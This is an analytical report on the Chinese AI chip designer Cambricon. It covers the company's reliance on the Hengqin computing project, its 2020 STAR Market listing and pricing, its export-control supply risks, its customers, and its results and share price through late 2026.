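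Sugon bought Cambricon's products for the AI computing centre that ICT had agreed on with the Hengqin authorities, not as ordinary stock for its servers. CAS funded the first phase and Sugon assembled it. Cambricon sold Sugon 63.45 million yuan of products for this phase, 99.4% of Sugon's purchases from it that year.

These sales were all made in 2019. The first phase's 63.45 million yuan and the second phase's 207.08 million add up to 270.53 million, or 60.94% of Cambricon's 2019 revenue, which is exactly the share the company reports for the whole Hengqin project. The CAS-funded project therefore accounted for about 80% of Cambricon's card sales, with only 15.4 million yuan of card sales outside it.

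The Hengqin authorities paid for the second phase themselves and bought it from Cambricon without competing bids. Cambricon pointed out that no customer still provided more than half of its revenue, but this was true only because the money for Hengqin came through two buyers.

Cambricon responded to doubts about its cluster business by saying that the core of the business was its own chips and software, which gave it a strong ability to operate independently. This response addresses technology but does not show that Cambricon could find customers without the institute, and the company warned in its prospectus that its business could suffer if it did not get better at doing so. Its only cluster order in July 2020 was for another 185.7 million yuan of equipment and software for Hengqin, which was at risk of delay because the building work was unfinished.

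### The Entity List and the supply of chips

In December 2022 the US government put Cambricon and several subsidiaries on its Entity List. Suppliers need a licence to provide listed companies with goods or technology covered by US export rules, including some products made abroad with American technology. These restrictions could disrupt both the design and manufacture of Cambricon's chips. When the company went public in 2020, it had bought its wafers mainly from TSMC, and its design tools and ready-made circuit designs mainly from Cadence, Synopsys and ARM.

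Cambricon still describes the Entity List as a risk to its supply chain, and does not name its main suppliers. One of them received 4.2 billion yuan in 2025, or 55% of Cambricon's purchases. That supplier is probably a chip manufacturer, but it could be an agent, since Cambricon bought TSMC's wafers through one in 2019.

Cambricon's inventory grew from 1.8 billion yuan to 4.9 billion during 2025, mainly because it held more raw materials. The company also reported a stock of 857,057 chips and cards at the end of the year, over seven times the 117,436 it sold in 2025. Even if finished products made up the entire inventory, their average book value would be less than 5,800 yuan, while the data-centre products sold that year cost Cambricon roughly 25,000 yuan per unit. Most of the stock must therefore be cheaper products, perhaps small chips such as the MLU220.

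Access to advanced manufacturing may well limit how much Cambricon can sell, but these figures exclude orders it could not fill, so they cannot show by how much. Cambricon still produced about five times as many chips and cards in 2025 as in 2024.

### Customers and models up to 2026

By 2025 Cambricon received almost no revenue from the clusters that had once provided two thirds of it. The cloud product line brought in 6.48 billion yuan, or 99.7% of the total. Its revenue rose to about five and a half times the 2024 level, while the number of chips and cards sold only tripled. Cambricon was evidently selling more expensive products, possibly including more whole servers.

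The buyers had changed too. In 2025 Cambricon reported large installations at telecommunications operators, financial institutions and internet companies. In the first half of 2026, when revenue reached 6.0 billion yuan, it attributed its growth mainly to leading finance and internet companies. It had also begun to supply retail chains, which use its products to count visitors and inspect shops.

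Revenue still came from very few customers. The five largest provided 92% of it in 2023, 95% in 2024 and 89% in 2025. The largest in 2025 paid 1.70 billion yuan and the second 1.40 billion. Four of the five were new that year and together provided about 70% of revenue. This turnover is a risk, since large buyers that arrive within a year could also leave quickly. But none of the five was a related party, so Cambricon's card sales no longer depended on Sugon as they had in 2019.

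Support for widely used models has made it easier to win such customers. When a company releases a model, Cambricon's engineers adapt Neuware to run it so that buyers do not have to. Cambricon had DeepSeek-V3.2 running on the day of its release in 2025, and also supported versions of Alibaba's Qwen and Tencent's Hunyuan. By mid-2026 its inference software also covered the GLM, Kimi and MiniMax families. The company has adapted its training software to DeepSeek, Qwen and Hunyuan models too, though training a model is harder than running a finished one.

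Cambricon is designing its next processors around large models. It plans to make separate chips for training, for inference with language models, and for inference with models that also handle images or video, and a switch chip to connect processors. It was still developing the new architecture in August 2026.

The named customers are mostly from the early years. Cambricon's filings confirm that Sugon, Inspur, Kingsoft Cloud and the cluster buyers of 2019 were customers, and the ride-hailing company Didi tested the MLU100 in a joint research project. For 2025, the company discloses how much its largest customers paid but not who they are, so any names in circulation are unconfirmed. The list of supported models does not identify customers either, because anyone can download Qwen or DeepSeek and run it on Cambricon's chips, even if Alibaba or DeepSeek has never bought one.

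## The 2020 STAR Market listing and the results since

Cambricon began trading on Shanghai's STAR Market on 20 July 2020, after losing money in each of the three years covered by its prospectus. The Shanghai Stock Exchange had opened this board for technology companies a year earlier. China's older boards required a record of profits, but a company could list on the STAR Market based on other criteria, such as revenue and spending on research and development (R&D).

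### The listing standard, with and without Hengqin

In 2020 an ordinary applicant could choose among five standards. Cambricon chose the second, which had three requirements:

- an expected market value of at least 1.5 billion yuan
- revenue of at least 200 million yuan in the latest year
- R&D spending over three years of at least 15% of revenue over the same three years

Cambricon met all of these requirements. Its 2019 revenue was 443.9 million yuan. From 2017 to 2019 it spent 813.0 million yuan on R&D, or 142.93% of its 568.8 million yuan in revenue over the same period. At the issue price, the company was later valued at 25.76 billion yuan, 17 times the minimum.

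Cambricon passed the revenue requirement by the narrowest margin, and much of that revenue came from the Hengqin computing project. Without the project's 270.5 million yuan, revenue in 2019 would have been about 173 million, or 27 million below the threshold. With either of the project's two phases alone, Cambricon would still have passed. It was entitled to include the project because the standard counts all audited revenue, including revenue from a single large project.

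The table applies the same subtraction to all five standards.

| Standard | Minimum value (yuan) | Main other tests | Actual figures | Without Hengqin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 billion | Two years of profit totalling 50 million, or one year of profit and revenue of 100 million | Fail | Fail |
| Second | 1.5 billion | Revenue of 200 million and the 15% R&D ratio | Pass | Fail |
| Third | 2 billion | Revenue of 300 million and three-year operating cash flow of 100 million | Fail | Fail |
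| Fourth | 3 billion | Revenue of 300 million | Pass | Fail |
| Fifth | 4 billion | A large market, early results and a clear technological advantage | Uncertain | Uncertain |

Cambricon could therefore also have used the fourth standard, but not without the revenue from Hengqin. Only the fifth had no minimum for revenue or profit. Its wording could include a chip designer, but the first companies to use it were drug developers, and the exchange would have had to judge whether Cambricon's technology qualified.

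### The review and the price

The exchange reviews a STAR application by sending the company written questions. The company and its sponsor, the investment bank that vouches for it, publish their answers, and a listing committee then votes. If the committee approves, the China Securities Regulatory Commission decides whether to register the share issue.

The exchange accepted Cambricon's application in March 2020, and the committee approved it on 2 June. The final prospectus opens with 14 specific warnings, including one that gives Hengqin's exact share of revenue. Cambricon probably added some of this detail in response to the exchange's questions.

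The underwriters, the banks that sold the shares, collected bids from institutions on 3 July. They removed the highest bids, which made up about 10% of the shares requested. Cambricon and the underwriters then set the price at 64.39 yuan a share, no higher than the lowest of several medians and averages of the remaining bids.

According to the issue announcement in 中国证券报 (2020), valid bids totalled 1,316 times the shares initially set aside for institutions. This figure exaggerates real demand, because bidders did not have to pay in advance and could ask for far more shares than they expected to receive.

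The bids were also very close together. The underwriters excluded everything above 64.53 yuan, so the valid bids, which made up 89% of the shares requested, all lay within a range of 0.14 yuan. Institutions that had valued such an unusual company independently would probably not have agreed so closely. They were more likely guessing which price would get them shares.

### What Cambricon sold and what it planned to buy

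Cambricon issued 40.1 million new shares, 10.02% of the enlarged company, and existing shareholders sold none. The issue raised 2.58 billion yuan, or 2.50 billion after fees. That was about 300 million less than the 2.80 billion Cambricon had planned to spend:

| Planned use | Million yuan |
|---|---|
| Data-centre training chip and system | 700 |
| Data-centre inference chip and system | 600 |
| Edge chip and system | 601 |
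| Working capital | 900 |

Each of the three chip projects was due to take three years. Funding them all in full would leave Cambricon about 600 million yuan for working capital.

Three large companies that hoped to work with Cambricon bought shares in the issue and agreed to hold them for a year. The holding company of the appliance maker Midea invested 200 million yuan, the phone maker OPPO 100 million and the computer maker Lenovo 80 million. OPPO and Cambricon also agreed to explore uses for AI chips in phones and other devices, but OPPO did not commit to buying any.

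On the first day of trading, the shares opened at 250 yuan and closed at 212.40, 230% above the issue price. Cambricon was then worth about 85 billion yuan, or 191 times its 2019 revenue. The new shares were worth 8.5 billion yuan, almost 6 billion more than Cambricon had raised by issuing them, and that gain went to the investors who had received them.

### Why the 2019 loss was so large

Cambricon lost 1.18 billion yuan in 2019, but 944 million of that was share-based pay. When a company gives staff shares for less than they are worth, it must record the difference as an expense. No cash leaves the company, but the other shareholders end up owning a smaller part of it.

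The table gives Cambricon's figures in millions of yuan, with R&D calculated from its share of revenue.

| | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 7.8 | 117.0 | 443.9 |
| R&D spending | 29.9 | 240.1 | 543.0 |
| Net loss | 380.7 | 41.0 | 1,179.0 |
| Share-based pay | 364.0 | 0.2 | 943.8 |
| Loss without non-recurring items | 28.9 | 171.9 | 376.7 |
| Cash used in operations | 23.5 | 55.5 | 201.8 |

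The net loss fell sharply in 2018 and then rose to a record, mainly because of when staff received shares. The loss excluding non-recurring items is a better guide to the business, and it grew every year. Cambricon spent more on R&D than it earned in revenue in all three years.

Excluding share-based pay, Cambricon's 2019 loss was 235 million yuan. The table shows a larger adjusted loss for its ordinary business, 377 million yuan, because that figure also excludes non-recurring gains, probably mostly government grants.

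### The risks and the argument over the price

Cambricon told investors that it might not make a profit for several years and could be delisted. Under the STAR rules of the time, it would have qualified for delisting if it made a loss and its annual revenue fell below 100 million yuan, or if its debts exceeded its assets. The exchange would then have delisted it without first suspending the shares.

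The revenue threshold was relevant, though still some way off. Cambricon forecast revenue of 82 to 86 million yuan for the first half of 2020, 12% to 16% less than a year earlier, and a loss of 210 to 230 million yuan. It blamed the pandemic and lower licence income from HiSilicon. It still expected full-year revenue to grow, but also expected a much larger loss excluding non-recurring items.

Other warnings concerned Cambricon's few customers and suppliers, its reliance on outside funding, and the chance of more large charges for staff shares. The company had an accumulated deficit of 855 million yuan, so shareholders could not expect a dividend soon.

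The issue price was 58 times Cambricon's 2019 revenue per share. Cambricon and its underwriters compared this with five listed companies whose average multiple was 34.5. The image-software company ArcSoft and the memory-interface chip designer Montage had higher multiples than Cambricon, at 64.6 and 66.2. The other three ranged from 4.3 to 21.6. None of the five closely resembled a company selling AI processors to data centres, so the comparison was weak evidence of whether the price was reasonable.

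A better argument for the price was that private investors had recently paid almost as much. At 64.39 yuan, the shares that existed before the issue were worth 23.2 billion yuan, about 5% more than the value implied by the September 2019 funding round. Cambricon also had working products and a rare position in the Chinese market. CICC (2020), which had an interest in promoting the shares as one of the underwriters, described the listing as the first by an AI chip designer on China's domestic share market and the largest there by an unprofitable semiconductor company.

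The case against buying the shares rested mainly on Cambricon's revenue. HiSilicon was leaving as a customer, and most of the 2019 growth came from the Hengqin project, which Cambricon could not count on repeating. Excluding that project, the price was about 149 times revenue. The underwriters' risk notice warned that the shares could fall below the issue price, which happened in 2022.

### Five more years of losses, then a profit

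Cambricon's results since 2019, in billions of yuan, were:

| Period | Revenue | Net profit or loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 0.46 | −0.43 |
| 2021 | 0.72 | −0.82 |
| 2022 | 0.73 | −1.26 |
| 2023 | 0.71 | −0.85 |
| 2024 | 1.17 | −0.45 |
| 2025 | 6.50 | 2.06 |
| January–September 2026 | 9.53 | 3.71 |

The sceptics were largely right for the first four years. Revenue was almost flat from 2021 to 2023, and losses from 2020 to 2024 totalled about 3.8 billion yuan, far more than the listing had raised. Cambricon sold new shares to selected investors in 2023 and again in 2025. However, its revenue never came near the delisting threshold.

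Cambricon's results improved abruptly in 2025, as large data-centre customers began to buy in volume. 证券时报's *暴涨超12%，寒武纪股价重上1000元* (2026) reported that profit for the first nine months of 2026 was 80% higher than for all of 2025. Cambricon's combined profit over these 21 months was slightly more than its total losses from 2017 to 2024.

Cambricon spent 1.23 billion yuan on R&D in those nine months, 45% more than a year earlier. This was 12.9% of revenue, below the 15% over three years that it had needed to qualify for listing. Share-based pay, which caused most of the 2019 loss, reduced the nine-month profit by only about 190 million yuan. Cambricon's income tax was close to zero, probably because it could offset earlier losses against its profits. Once it has used up those losses, its profits may grow more slowly than its sales.

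### Who kept their shares

Chinese law prevented early investors from selling for a year after the listing. Many then sold some or all of their shares before Cambricon became profitable. By 30 September 2026, none of the outside funds that had invested before the listing was among the company's ten largest shareholders, and the tenth-largest held only 0.39%.

The State Development and Investment Corporation's fund and its associated fund together owned 7.35% of Cambricon before the listing, or about 39 million shares after adjusting for the 2026 bonus issue. Neither is on the list of the ten largest shareholders, so each can hold at most about 2.4 million shares, and together they must have disposed of more than 85% of their shares. The list does not give the dates or prices, so their returns are unknown.

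The September 2026 holdings of Chen Tianshi, the Aixi staff partnership and the institute show no net sale after adjusting for the bonus issue.

### A large stock and little cash

Cambricon's operations produced only 228 million yuan of cash in the first nine months of 2026, despite the profit of 3.71 billion. Most of the difference went into inventory, which rose from 4.94 billion yuan at the end of 2025 to 11.66 billion, more than half of the company's total assets. Advance payments to suppliers also quadrupled, to 3.04 billion.

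Suppliers financed much of this, as the amount Cambricon owed them in trade bills and other payables rose by about 5.7 billion yuan. Customers had paid only 141 million yuan in advance, so they bore little of the risk.

A large inventory makes sense for a company whose access to manufacturing is uncertain, and Cambricon will need it if sales keep doubling. But AI chips become outdated quickly. If the large customers of 2025 and 2026 reduce their orders, Cambricon will still have to pay its suppliers and may have to write down its inventory.

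### The autumn 2026 fall and the gain since the listing

On 30 June 2026, Cambricon became the first STAR Market company worth more than 1 trillion yuan, when its shares traded at 1,593 yuan, according to 中金在线's *科创板首支万亿市值大票诞生！寒武纪年初至今累计上涨75%，历史新高* (2026). AI shares then fell, and Cambricon's fell with them despite strong results. Yicai Global's *Cambricon Announces Record Third-Quarter Results Amid AI Boom* (2026) reported that the shares closed at 968 yuan on 26 October, up 3.8% after the announcement. The next day they fell 5.7% to 913 yuan.

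Ge (2026), in *Chart of the Day*, attributed the fall to doubts about the returns on AI investment. Hygon, another large Chinese chip designer, had also lost more than 40% since its high around July, although its profit was rising. This suggests that investors were revaluing the whole industry rather than reacting to bad news from Cambricon. On 3 November Cambricon's market value dropped below 500 billion yuan during trading (东方财富网, *寒武纪跌超8% 市值跌破五千亿*, 2026), half its June level.

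The shares recovered part of the loss in late November, rising 16% during trading on 27 November to 1,093.91 yuan (郑, *寒武纪股价重回1000元以上*, 2026). Tighter American export controls had raised hopes for Chinese chips generally. The benefit to Cambricon is less certain because, according to brokerage research cited in Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Chip Stocks Rally as US Export Curbs Spur Demand* (2026), leading Chinese AI developers were turning to Huawei and Alibaba as suppliers.

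On 1 December the shares closed at 1,067.20 yuan, down 6.8% that day, according to 东方财富网's *科创板平均股价42.15元，12股股价超300元* (2026). A direct comparison with the issue price of 64.39 yuan would understate the gain, because the bonus issue of May 2026 turned every 10 shares into 14.9:

value now of one share bought in 2020 = 1,067.20 × 1.49 = about 1,590 yuan

An investor who bought at the issue price therefore had 24.7 times the original investment, before dividends, while one who bought at the first day's close had about 7.5 times.

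Nearly all of the gain since the issue matches the growth in sales. Cambricon's revenue in the four quarters to September 2026 was about 11.4 billion yuan, roughly 26 times the 2019 figure. At the 1 December close, the company was worth about 59 times that revenue, almost the same multiple as at the listing. Unlike at the listing, it now makes a profit, but its market value was still about 160 times its profit for the same four quarters.

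Cambricon would have to grow much more to justify such a price. In Morningstar's *688256* on 3 December, Phelix Lee and Carlyn Tan forecast that revenue would grow by an average of 89% a year to 2028, but still called the shares "grossly overvalued". They expect Cambricon's share of the Chinese market to rise from 7% in 2025 to a peak of 17% by 2027, then decline as Huawei and the large cloud companies' own chips gain ground. Cambricon has lost business before when a customer began designing its own chips.
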